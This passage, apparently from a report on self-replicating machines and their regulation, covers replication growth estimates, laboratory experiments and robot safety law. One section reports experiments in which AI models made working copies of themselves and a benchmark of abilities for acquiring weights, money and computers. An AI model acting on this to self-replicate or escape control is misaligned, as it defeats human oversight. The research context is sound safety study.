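Freitas concluded that all of his scenarios "appear to permit early detection by vigilant monitoring", which is reasonable for most of them. Replicators on the seabed would give off detectable heat before they had used a billionth of the carbon there. Replicators that used rock and sunlight would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of living things on land.

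Freitas's airborne replicators would be much harder to catch in time. They would take carbon from carbon dioxide in the air and run on sunlight. Each would be about half a thousandth of a millimetre across and would copy itself in about 46 minutes. Starting from one robot, they would block 1% of the world's sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after two days. By his estimate, instruments that measure sunlight would detect them only once they blocked 1%, about three and a half hours before the sky was completely dark.

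He proposes a defence using a fleet of tiny robots that cannot replicate. People would launch 88 kg of them from each of a million sites, and together the robots would lower a fine net through the atmosphere to catch the replicators. One sweep takes about 24 hours, so the sky would go dark long before the first sweep finished.

Freitas had two answers to this. First, once the replicators block the sun, they deprive one another of power and stop multiplying exponentially. They would then need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air, which gives the defenders time to catch up. Second, he thought better dust monitors might detect the replicators at less than a hundred-millionth of their full number. But the population grows so fast that even this would give only about 14 hours' warning, which is still less time than one sweep takes. He suggested that a faster system could filter the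 whole atmosphere in 15 minutes, but it would need 10,000 times as much netting.

So Freitas's claim about early detection is true only in a weak sense. The defenders might save most of the carbon in the atmosphere, but the sun would probably disappear for a time first. They would also need a million launch sites stocked in advance with robots that nobody knows how to build. Freitas's recommendations also included a moratorium on foraging replicators, so he didn't rely on detection alone.

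### The factory on the Moon

In 1979, a group advising NASA considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of machinery. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that this would have taken 6,000 years with ordinary machinery but less than 20 with machinery that could copy itself.

A doubling time of about a year would fit these figures. Ten doublings would turn one factory into 1,024, which could then make the million tons in about six years, for a total of 16 years.

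The leaders of the 1980 summer study at first avoided full self-replication because it was controversial. NASA's head, Robert Frosch, insisted that someone look at it, and four participants, including Freitas, broke away to form their own team. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the resulting plan, in which a rocket would deliver a 100-ton "seed" that would grow into the full factory.

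The team knew that closure was the hard part and proposed reviewing the design repeatedly to find and remove each gap. Even a small gap, such as the imported microchips, can greatly slow growth. Suppose each new factory needs five tons of parts from Earth, a closure of 95% by mass, and rockets deliver 500 tons a year. The number of factories doubles every year until it reaches 128, but after that the imported parts are enough for only 100 new factories a year. After 20 years there are about 1,400 factories instead of a million. This assumes that nobody stockpiles parts in the early years, so a regulator would have to watch for stockpiling.

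People would also control the factory remotely and could redesign each generation before it was built. Under the development plan, the team would start with a computer and robot arms that could assemble a second set from ready-made sections. It would then use smaller and smaller parts, and finally have the arms build the machines that make the parts. The resulting factory would be remotely controlled at first, but would later run entirely by itself.

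Distance would give some protection, since a runaway factory on the Moon could not easily reach the Earth. But the team also hoped that later factories would make space probes and seeds for other worlds. One member, Georg von Tiesenhausen, later proposed that NASA study replicating systems and how to achieve closure, but apparently nothing came of it.

### Factories on Earth

Calculations for robots on Earth usually start with a robot's financial return. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that a $100,000 humanoid robot would earn a return of 200% a year. It concludes that the robot would pay for itself in less than six months, so the number of robots could double within months even if their own earnings paid for all the new ones. Outside investment might speed this up until growth was limited by how fast factories could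 build robots.

This is a useful estimate of the incentive to build robots, but a weaker guide to how fast they would multiply. The return depends on robots doing valuable work at today's wages, and it would fall as millions of them competed for the same jobs. It also depends on how productive the robots are. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that the Chinese company UBTECH admits its Walker S2 humanoid is only 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker. At that level, a robot takes two to three times as long to pay for itself as one that matches a human worker.

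Forethought also expects doubling times to shrink as manufacturers gain experience, and suggests that very advanced robots might eventually multiply as fast as fruit flies. A reader who replied to Forethought's essay *The industrial explosion* thought biology might offer a shortcut. Fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days without a worldwide supply chain, and the reader imagined breeding something similar and merging it into large biological robots, which would then build ordinary factories and mines. Nobody knows how to do this, but such robots would be much closer to foraging replicators than to a factory, because they would not depend on parts that people could withhold.

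Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, avoids the problem of prices in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by looking at physical goods. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes that AI and robots can do all the work, then uses another of von Neumann's methods to calculate how fast the economy could grow if it put its output back into building more machines.

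Binder finds that the automated economy would double about once a year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction time. If it reinvested only half of its output, it would double every 20 months. Without fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years. The first doubling would take longer because today's economy has few suitable robots. Total production would need several years to double, and electricity generation about four.

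The calculation treats the whole industrial economy, including its mines and power stations, as one replicator, so it accounts for closure, which estimates for a single factory might ignore. Its weakness is that it assumes machines can do everything. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines an economy in which some essential physical tasks are very costly or impossible to automate. If even one such task can't be automated at all, the economy still needs human workers, however much computing power it has.

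Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers could move into those jobs from all the others, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. By then, he expects, someone would have automated the rest. This may be a good answer for an economist, since 20-fold growth would transform any country, but the safety argument involves much more growth. Twenty-fold growth is a little over four doublings, whereas 1,000 robots need 20 doublings to become a billion. If the last few tasks proved hard to automate, people would keep some control over the process for a long time.

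People can also expand production very quickly without any self-replication. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, mostly leaves out robots that build robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that output was doubling every six months. They don't expect this trend to be reliable, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Output of industrial robot arms, a mature product, takes about eight years to double.

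Denain and Rivière then imagine that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027. New factories would take at least six to nine months to build in China, and usually two years or more in the West. Precision gearboxes would also run short, since current supplies are enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Even so, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Production would have to double about every nine to 12 months from the 200,000 a year they project for 2027. That is roughly as fast as Binder's automated economy grows, but people would still be running the factories, so rapid growth in the number of robots is poor evidence that they have begun to reproduce.

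Zaccone and his colleagues separate growth from an industry that people organise from growth that the robots add themselves. Their baseline starts from forecasts of a billion humanoids by 2050 and reaches about four billion in 2100. It sets the robots' own contribution to zero because nobody has measured it. If that contribution added a net 4% a year from 2050, robots would outnumber people between 2083 and 2100, depending on whether a larger fleet made each robot more or less productive.

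### The share of robot-building that robots do

Robot arms already help to manufacture other robots, so the contribution is certainly above zero. About five million robots now work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). The most advertised example of robots making robots is a plant that UBTECH opened in Liuzhou, in southern China, on 12 September 2026. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) gives its capacity as 10,000 humanoids a year and describes it as "robots making robots".

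The humanoids there mostly load and unload pallets and carry materials around the plant, while other equipment, such as robot arms and rotating workbenches, is used for the final assembly (*Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf*, 2026). The Turkish newspaper Sözcü reports in *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* that special-purpose machines and human workers still do much of the precision work. UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work its own robots do, according to MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026).

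The figure of ten minutes per robot is the planned interval between finished robots leaving the line, not the replication time. Each robot may spend much longer in the plant. At that pace, 10,000 robots take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one shift a day for most of a year. These figures don't give the time a group of robots would need to build another group and another plant.

Closure is even lower if it counts making the parts as well as assembling them. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, has a production system with over 150 workstations and has approved hundreds of suppliers, according to eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone*. Robots might do all the assembly in such a plant and still depend on hundreds of other companies for parts.

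### How much time a warning gives

Suppose 1,000 self-copying robots turn out to have a dangerous fault, and their number doubles three times while people notice the fault, confirm it and agree on a response. By then there are 8,000 robots. The same eightfold growth would turn a million robots into eight million, or 125 million into a billion. The time it takes for three doublings can vary enormously.

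| Machines | Doubling time | Three doublings | From 1% of the final number to all of it | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas's airborne replicators | 32 minutes | 1.6 hours | 3.5 hours | 11 hours |
| Robots that double monthly | 1 month | 3 months | 6.6 months | 20 months |
| Robots that double yearly | 1 year | 3 years | 6.6 years | 20 years |

People would also have to remove the machines faster than they multiplied. If the population doubled every month, people would have to destroy or disable half of it every month just to keep it from growing. If it doubled every year, they would have 12 times as long, and if the robots depended on imported chips or gearboxes, stopping the supply might be enough.

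The calculations in the table assume that such machines can be built. They take the replication time as an input, and a machine that can't complete a copy has no replication time. Freitas took his replication times from theoretical designs, mostly by the engineer Eric Drexler, and thought that replicators able to consume the biosphere would be very hard to build and highly unlikely to arise by accident. Binder assumes an AI that can do any human job, and he says current systems are not close to that.

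Confident experts have previously misjudged how soon a self-copying factory could be built. Freitas and Merkle record that in 1979 Frosch said the technology for one already existed and engineers could complete the development in "a decade or so". Nobody has built one in the 47 years since, but that doesn't prove it is impossible, because Frosch left NASA in 1981 and his successors chose not to fund the plan.

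## Laboratory experiments on machines and AI models that copy themselves

The growth calculations assume that machines can copy themselves, but nearly all the self-copying machines engineers have built so far only join parts that people made and laid out beforehand. The experiments are still useful because they show which steps machines can do alone and which limits on copying might work.

### Robots assembled from ready-made modules

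By 2005, researchers had reported only two physical devices that could replicate, according to *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), a Cornell University press release. One used Lego parts that moved along tracks. The other was a set of wooden tiles that tumbled into a new arrangement when someone shoved them.

*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes a Cornell robot made of identical cubes. Each cube was about 10 centimetres wide, with two halves that swivelled against each other and electromagnets on its faces. A stack of four cubes bent over, set one of its own cubes on the table and fetched more from feeding stations. It couldn't reach over a robot as tall as itself, so the unfinished copy helped by standing up. One copy took two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*. People kept the feeding stations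 stocked, and the table supplied electricity through contacts in its surface.

The robot can't make the cubes it is built from, each of which contains a motor and a computer. If the number of robots doubled every two and a half minutes, one robot would become a billion in 75 minutes, but that would require four billion cubes. In von Neumann's terms, the robot has a constructor but doesn't need a copier, because every cube comes with the complete replication program already installed.

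Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology want robots that build more robots when a construction job is large enough to justify it. Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues (2022), in *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, calculated how much time this would save. Suppose robots build a cube from small blocks, fetching each one from a depot. If the cube's sides double in length, a single robot takes about 16 times as long, because there are eight times as many blocks and each trip is twice as long. If the number of robots also doubles, the job takes eight times as long. If the robots can also build larger robots that carry many blocks at once, it takes four times as long. A central computer works out how many robots of each size the job needs, so the copying has a planned end.

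In 2022 this copying happened only in simulation. The real robots could walk and place blocks, but their magnetic joints were too weak. In MIT News' *Flocks of assembler robots show potential for making larger structures*, the laboratory's director, Neil Gershenfeld, said the team was "almost — but not quite" able to have one robot make another that walks away.

*Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2024), by Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld, describes a robot that made a second robot by stacking eight modules with soldered joints. The two then built a small beam together. Each joint took about six minutes to melt and cool, so the seven joints needed at least 40 minutes. A person handed over every module and wired the new robot to a power supply. In walking tests on a beam, the robots failed 7.1% of the time, mostly because they couldn't detect a missed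 step. *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2025) describes a later MIT robot, for which self-assembly is still an "eventual" goal.

Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues at Columbia University built robots from motorised bars with magnets at both ends (*Robot Metabolism*, 2024). Each bar is 28 centimetres long, can stretch by about half, and costs more than $200 in materials. Six bars joined into a flat shape, which crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a slope. In another test, it dropped a "dead" bar and picked up a replacement.

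Copying worked less well. A seven-bar robot stood on a platform, reached through a slot and lifted the bars below until they formed a second tetrahedron, which took about ten minutes. The team kept changing the set-up over 61 trials, and after the last change the robot succeeded three times in ten. The new robot was not a complete copy because it had only six bars and no walking stick. A person controlled the bars in every physical experiment. The team also simulated 2,000 runs in which the bars moved at random for 20 minutes. The bars formed the six-bar flat shape in 44% of the runs but never a tetrahedron. Wyder and colleagues think more runs would have produced one, which is plausible but only a guess.

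The October 2026 robot from the same laboratory keeps all its modules and builds its offspring entirely from spares, whereas Cornell's robot gave one of its own cubes to its offspring. Zhang and colleagues made three-module and five-module versions. The spare modules join while flat and fold into shape, and then a programmed movement pulls the two robots apart. A person steers the parent and judges by eye whether each module has docked. The team has not yet published how long a copy takes.

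Designing robots is now much easier to automate than building them. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), an AI system designed robots and revised them using video of real tests. People assembled all 135 robots by hand from about 13,000 pieces, which took about 240 hours, including repairs and filming.

### A printer that makes its own plastic parts

RepRap, a 3D printer from the University of Bath, can print many of its own parts but can't put them together. A team member in New Zealand assembled the first set the prototype printed, according to The Engineer's *Machine copies itself*.

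According to the RepRap project's website, the printer can make 70% of itself, and future versions will make their own circuitry but not their chips. *Towards a self manufacturing rapid prototyping machine* (2009), a Bath thesis, discusses a share of 94% and lists parts that the printer is unlikely to make until the far future, including the motors, the heating element and some of the electronics. A small share of missing parts can therefore stop a machine from copying itself, as with the lunar factory's imported microchips.

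Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) estimated in *RepRap* that the number of RepRaps grew to about 4,500 in two and a half years. If they all descended from one machine, the number doubled about every two and a half months. That is faster than most forecasts for robots, but people bought the parts the machines could not make and did the assembly.

The copying did not last. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) reports that a tiny fraction of owners print other printers, and that a mass-produced printer costs much less than a printed one. This is a good reason to doubt that companies on Earth will want self-copying machines for their own sake, since ordinary factories may be the cheaper way to make almost anything. The argument is weaker for the Moon, where there are no factories to compete with.

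### Clusters of frog cells

The experiment with the most generations used living material. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues took stem cells from frog embryos and let them clump into spheres of about 3,000 cells. The spheres grew tiny beating hairs and began to swim. The team put 12 of them in a dish six centimetres across with about 60,000 loose cells. The swimming spheres pushed loose cells into piles, and over five days the piles of at least 50 cells grew into new swimming spheres. No new spheres formed in dishes without parent spheres.

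The process soon died out. In four of five trials the spheres produced one generation, and in the fifth they produced two. The offspring got smaller each time, until they were too small to swim. People also had to move each generation to a new dish and add fresh cells.

The team then used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that keeps the best designs, changes them slightly at random and tests them again. It searched in simulation for a parent shape that could reproduce for longer, and found a C shape. The researchers sculpted 12 real clusters into this shape. Over three trials, these averaged three generations instead of 1.2, with a maximum of four. But the offspring were ordinary spheres, so they did not inherit the improvement.

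TRT World's *No cause for concern* describes the clusters as confined to the laboratory and easy to extinguish. Withholding loose cells stops them from reproducing.

### How complete the copies were

| Experiment | What people supplied | Time for one copy | Generations | Closure | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zykov and colleagues | Finished, programmed cubes | 2.5 minutes | 1 | Near zero | A |
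| Jones and colleagues (RepRap) | Motors, electronics, plastic and all assembly | Depends on the person building it | No fixed limit | About 70% of parts | Between A and B |
| Kriegman and colleagues | Living frog cells | 5 days | 2, or 4 from C-shaped parents | Near zero | A |
| Abdel-Rahman and colleagues | Finished modules | Simulated only | None in hardware | Near zero | A |
| Smith and colleagues | Finished modules | Over 40 minutes | 1 | Near zero | A |
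| Wyder and colleagues | Finished bars | About 10 minutes | 1, incomplete | Near zero | A |
| Zhang and colleagues | Finished modules | Not yet published | 1 | Near zero | A |

Nothing in the table is a complete case B factory or belongs in case D. The frog clusters look a little like foraging replicators because they gather material from their surroundings, but that material is living cells that people put there.

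Hod Lipson, who led the Cornell work and now runs the Columbia laboratory, said in Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse* that runaway copying isn't an issue while people have to make the parts. He is right about these machines, but nobody designed their dependence on people as a safeguard, and his own laboratory hopes to reduce it. Wyder and colleagues, including Lipson, want robots to sustain themselves because they doubt that human engineers will be able to maintain the growing number of machines. Regulators should therefore pay more attention to rising closure than to another robot that stacks finished modules.

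### Safeguards that builders propose

The most detailed proposals come from people who want to build replicators. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, is developing a self-copying machine for the Moon, which would be a case B factory. His team has nearly finished a 3D-printable electric motor but has not yet printed a vacuum tube, which the design uses instead of microchips. If each machine made two more in each of 13 generations, there would be about two million.

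In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and the computer scientist A. E. Eiben consider how to control such a population. Eiben had already proposed EvoSphere, a system in which robots reproduce at a single site. Computers can freely combine and vary the robots' designs, but only the site can build new robots, so its operators can end all reproduction by shutting it down. Robots already at work would keep running, so a shutdown wouldn't help much if the fault were in them.

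Using a single site also gives up exponential growth, the main attraction of self-replication, and Ellery and Eiben judge it impractical for the Moon. They prefer to control two supplies. The machines would need salt from Earth to make magnets, glass and silicone, and people could stop sending it. They would also need tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from a central store near the Moon's south pole, but the store might become a bottleneck as the machines multiplied. Cutting off salt wouldn't work on Mars, or on Earth, where salt is plentiful.

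As a further safeguard, each machine's neural networks would not learn after manufacture. Each machine could receive messages but not send them, so that machines could not pool their computing power. A counter would limit the number of generations, much as some living cells can divide only a fixed number of times.

The remaining proposal is to prevent copying errors. If a machine's instructions were a billion bits long and copying corrupted one bit in a million, each offspring would inherit about 1,000 errors. If the machine instead kept three sets of instructions and took a majority vote on every bit, an error would get through only when at least two sets were wrong in the same place. The chance of that is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per bit, so about one offspring in 330 would inherit an error. With five sets, about one in 100 million would. In a population of two million, roughly 6,000 machines would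 be faulty with three sets, and probably none with five.

This protection requires very few resources, but the calculation assumes that errors occur independently in each set. A fault in the circuit that counts the votes could affect every bit, and voting does not protect against someone who deliberately changes all five sets.

Ellery and Eiben also ask whether people should let replicators evolve. Evolution might adapt machines to conditions their designers did not foresee, and people could try to steer it by choosing which traits to reward. Ellery and Eiben doubt that anyone could fully steer it, and argue that "partial control is more dangerous than no control" because it creates an illusion of safety. This seems too strong, since each of their own safeguards is only partial, and they concede that error correction may slow evolution without halting it. An imperfect safeguard is still valuable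 if it holds for a million copies and the job needs only a thousand.

They also suggest designing the instructions so that every error produces a machine that can't reproduce, which is close to one of Bostrom's ideas. This would remove the problem, but someone would have to show that it held for every possible error in a very complicated machine.

### When a safeguard slows reproduction

Selection works against any safety feature that slows copying. Suppose each robot must pass a long inspection before it can reproduce, and a copying error removes this requirement from one robot's instructions. Even if the robots have no goals, that robot's descendants multiply faster because they skip the inspection, and they make up a growing share of the population.

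If safe robots double in a time Tₛ and faulty ones in a shorter time T_f, the ratio of faulty to safe robots after a time t is:

R(t) = R₀ × 2^(t/T_f − t/Tₛ)

Here R₀ is the ratio at the start. Suppose safe robots double every 12 months and faulty ones every six. The ratio then doubles every year, so if one robot in a million is faulty at the start, faulty robots will equal safe ones in number after about 20 years. If skipping the inspection saves only one month in 12, they take about 220 years. A safeguard that adds little time therefore lasts much longer. For machines that copy themselves in hours instead of months, the 20 years would shrink to ten days.

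A generation counter creates the strongest selection, because normal machines stop copying themselves when they reach their limit and only machines with broken counters continue to multiply. Ellery and Eiben would therefore store several copies of the counter.

The frog-cell experiment hints at how this could happen. The evolutionary algorithm rewarded designs only for completing more generations, and it found a shape that delayed the natural decline, although it was not programmed to defeat a safety limit. The algorithm worked on simulated clusters, so the result is not evidence that real machines would evolve the same way, but it suggests that a limit on copying is a poor safeguard if designers or natural selection reward copying.

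In the RepRap project, by contrast, printers that print printers became rare because people chose which machines to make, and they mostly chose cheap factory models. A slow but safe design can likewise survive if customers or regulators decide what gets built.

When changes arise from copying errors and not from anyone's choice, safeguards outside the machine's instructions are better. An error can delete a counter or an inspection, but machines that depend on an outside supply of microchips would have to gain the ability to make chips or do without them, which is much harder than losing a safety check.

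None of the robot experiments tested these safeguards against evolution, because the robots did not pass on instructions that could change from one copy to the next. Cornell's cubes came with their program already installed, and MIT's robots got their plans from a central computer. Keeping the instructions off the robots, as MIT did, may itself be one of the simplest safeguards.

### AI models that copy themselves

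AI models need much less help to copy themselves than physical machines do. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two openly available models a set of software tools and told them to make a working copy of themselves. Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine of ten. In March 2025 the same group reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems it tested had succeeded. The systems already had access to their own files, and the copy could run on the same computer, so the task was easier than spreading to a well-secured computer elsewhere.

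RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, tests more of the abilities an AI system would need to spread by itself. Its 20 kinds of task involve obtaining the model's files, acquiring money and computers, installing a copy and keeping it running. Of the five models the institute tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. It had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and on nine when given only the hardest versions. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. Developers have since replaced those models with far more capable ones, so the failures of 2025 are weak evidence about what systems can do in late 2026.

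Software copying is also much faster. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about 19 minutes. The copy needs a powerful computer to run on, but it can use an existing one, so the limits are access, money and the number of suitable machines. Governments can restrict the parts and energy that each new robot needs, but to limit software copies they would have to protect the models' files and the computers that could run them.

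A rule against physical self-replication also would not cover an AI system that copied itself onto a case C fleet, because the system would not have made any new parts.

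## How safety standards for robots work and what the accident record shows

The safeguards proposed for self-copying machines are mostly untried, but engineers and regulators have decades of experience with ordinary robots. That experience is the best argument for relying on standards, although nearly all of it comes from robots that stayed where people put them and followed instructions programmers had written.

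### One robot, from design to recall

A German company that starts selling a robot arm for stacking warehouse boxes in mid-2027 must follow the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. The rules apply from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work.

The Regulation sets goals, and technical standards describe ways to reach them. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. One part is for the company that makes the robot arm and the other is for the company that installs it, because an arm that is harmless by itself may be dangerous when it holds a knife. Companies don't have to follow a standard, but if the European Union has officially recognised it, authorities presume that a machine built to that standard meets the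 legal requirements the standard covers.

The maker first decides what the arm is for and identifies foreseeable misuse. A worker in a hurry may climb over a fence to free a jammed box, so the maker can't assume that everyone will stay outside. The maker then lists the hazards. The arm could hit someone, crush them against a wall, drop a box on them or restart while they are repairing it.

For each hazard, the maker estimates how bad the injury could be and how likely it is. A blow from a fast, heavy arm could kill, but is unlikely if people rarely go near it. A pinched finger is far less serious but may be much more likely.

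The maker must then reduce the risks in a fixed order. It first tries to design the hazard out, for example by making the arm lighter or slower. If danger remains, it adds guards or protective devices, such as a fence or a sensor that stops the arm. It may rely on warnings and training only after taking these steps, so it can't use a "Keep away" label in place of a fence it could have provided.

If the maker uses a laser scanner instead of a fence, its engineers must work out how far away the scanner has to detect a person. The usual formula is:

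S = KT + C

Here K is walking speed, which engineers assume to be 1.6 metres a second, and T is the time the arm takes to stop after the scanner detects someone. C is an allowance for how far a person can reach past the edge of the detection zone, about 1.2 metres for a scanner at floor level. If the arm stops in half a second, the scanner must detect people at least two metres away. If a heavier gripper doubles the stopping time, the distance rises to 2.8 metres. An inspector can check this by measuring the stopping time and the distance.

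The protective stop can also fail. A common requirement for robots is less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. If 10,000 arms each ran for 2,000 hours a year, they would have fewer than 20 such failures a year, scattered over many warehouses. But this figure covers only parts that break at random. A software fault could affect all 10,000 arms. Engineers have no reliable way to estimate how often such faults occur, so they try to prevent them through careful development.

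The next step is conformity assessment, a check that the machine meets the rules before it goes on sale. Makers can do this themselves for most machines, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six riskier categories that an outside body must assess, including garage lifts and safety components that learn. The EU trusts makers because they know the design best, but they also have the most to gain from approving it. The law therefore requires them to keep their technical file for at least ten years, and authorities can ask for the source code if they need it to check compliance.

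The maker still has duties after the sale. It must make sure that later arms still match the approved design, and test samples where the risk justifies it. If the maker has reason to believe that an arm breaks the rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the arm. If the arm also endangers people, the maker must immediately tell the national authorities.

### Machines that change after sale

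The European Union also has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning machines that learn and may act differently after sale. The maker must assess the hazards of any change it intends the machine to undergo. The control system must keep the machine within a defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data about their decisions, and the data must be available for a year.

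If a machine learns how to perform a safety function, such as recognising a person in its path, an outside body must assess that function. The European Union explains that such systems depend on their training data and are hard to understand, which can make harm more likely and more severe. Software that cannot learn doesn't need this assessment.

Under these rules, a factory that copied itself would need to have copying in its defined task, and its owner would have to be able to correct it. But the risk assessment covers only changes that the maker intends and can foresee, and was not written for errors that build up in a replicator's instructions over many generations. If a goal cannot yet be fully achieved, the Regulation also requires the maker only to come as close as possible. This is sensible for noise or vibration, but it would be dangerous for a machine that might escape.

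*Embodied AI* argues that the duty to keep a machine correctable is too vague for a fully autonomous robot. Correction could mean intervening as the robot moves or sending it new software, and the user, the government or a private company could do the monitoring. The criticism is fair because a weekly software update would not protect someone the robot is about to hit.

In July 2026 the European Union removed machinery from the part of its AI Act that would have imposed requirements directly on high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. European trade union officials complain in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that this leaves AI safety functions without equivalent rules for two years. But the same law postponed the AI Act's requirements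 for AI in products to the same date, so keeping machinery under them would not have protected workers any sooner. The officials argue more convincingly that nobody yet knows how complete the replacement rules will be.

### Rules for humanoid robots

When a robot arm bolted to the floor has a fault, the safest response is usually to cut its power. But a humanoid stays upright by constantly moving its joints, so cutting its power may make it fall on the person the shutdown was meant to protect. In May 2025 ISO announced plans for a standard for humanoids. Until there is one, makers have to adapt standards written for other machines, such as ISO 10218 and ISO 13482, which covers service robots.

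In the EU, a humanoid robot sold for factory work counts as a machine and must meet the Machinery Regulation. It is less clear whether the Regulation covers humanoids sold for housework. It excludes many household appliances, such as washing machines, because other laws cover them, and a maker might argue that its robot is an appliance too.

The United States has relied mainly on general legal duties. OSHA, its workplace regulator, has long had no standard specifically for robots, but employers must protect workers from recognised serious hazards. Industry has adopted a national version of ISO 10218, and an injured customer can sue the maker. This leaves companies free to try new designs, but much of the law's effect comes after someone has been hurt.

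China's February 2026 framework is specifically for humanoids, but it is mostly a plan for which standards to write. Chinese officials have gone further with cars, announcing controls on over-the-air software updates, which can contain bugs or conceal defects, according to *Embodied AI*. Similar controls would suit humanoids, since an update can change what a robot does long after it has passed its tests.

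### Deaths and injuries from industrial robots

Industrial robots kill very few people. Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, counted 41 deaths in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023). That is fewer than two a year, out of about 5,000 US workplace deaths annually. About four in five involved a stationary robot, and in most cases the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. Many of the victims were doing maintenance, which requires people to go inside the robot's safety fence.

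Injuries are more common than deaths. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) searched the severe injury reports that American employers filed with OSHA between 2015 and 2022 and found 77 robot accidents. Fixed robots mostly amputated fingers or broke bones, while mobile robots tended to injure legs and feet.

This is a good record, but it can't be turned into a rate, because neither count includes the hours that people spent near robots. OSHA's reports also leave out many states that run their own safety programmes. More importantly, Layne's count stops in 2017, when most industrial robots repeated fixed movements behind fences. *Embodied AI* cites several reports that injuries rose at workplaces after AI-controlled robots arrived. The rise may partly reflect a faster pace of work rather than robots hitting people, but it is still a reason not to assume the old record will continue.

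The numbers support the conclusion that fences and protective stops protect people well from a machine that stays in one place, and that the remaining deaths tend to happen when someone has to get past those safeguards.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

Driverless cars are a better guide to robots that move among the public. The largest published comparison as of early 2025 came from Waymo, Google's sister company, whose cars had by then driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

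Kusano and his colleagues work for Waymo, but American companies have to report crashes of driverless cars to the federal government, so outsiders can check many of the underlying cases. The comparison with human drivers is harder to check because people don't report every minor crash, and they also drive on motorways and in snowstorms, which Waymo's cars mostly avoided at the time. These problems matter less for serious injuries, which people usually report, and an 85% difference is too large to explain away easily.

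The comparison could not establish much about deaths. American drivers have about 1.26 fatal injuries per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one in 56.7 million miles. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025, which helps, but estimating the rate of such rare events takes an enormous amount of driving.

If Waymo's safety advantage lasts as it expands, a pause on all autonomous robots would allow injuries that its cars would have prevented. But Waymo's accident record is very weak evidence that self-copying machines are safe, because its cars are built in ordinary factories and return to depots every day.

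### How California stopped Cruise

Ordinary regulation can also stop a product quickly, as it did with Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that was Waymo's main competitor. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

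California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later. In November it recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

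The suspension was in effect a moratorium on one company. It had no fixed end, but Cruise could apply to get its permits back if it satisfied the department. Waymo's cars kept running, so the public still had the technology even though one company had handled it badly. Supporters of standards hope for this kind of result, and a general pause would have been worse.

But regulators were slow to learn what had happened. The department said that Cruise had not initially shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. A law firm hired by Cruise found that employees had tried to play the whole video but had internet trouble, and that they did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. When a regulator depends on a company for evidence, the company can delay a suspension by withholding it.

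The 22-day delay mattered little because the number of cars stayed at about 950. Robots that doubled every month would have increased by about two-thirds in that time. Freitas's airborne replicators would have blocked out the sun 20 days before the delay ended.

### What tests before sale can't prove

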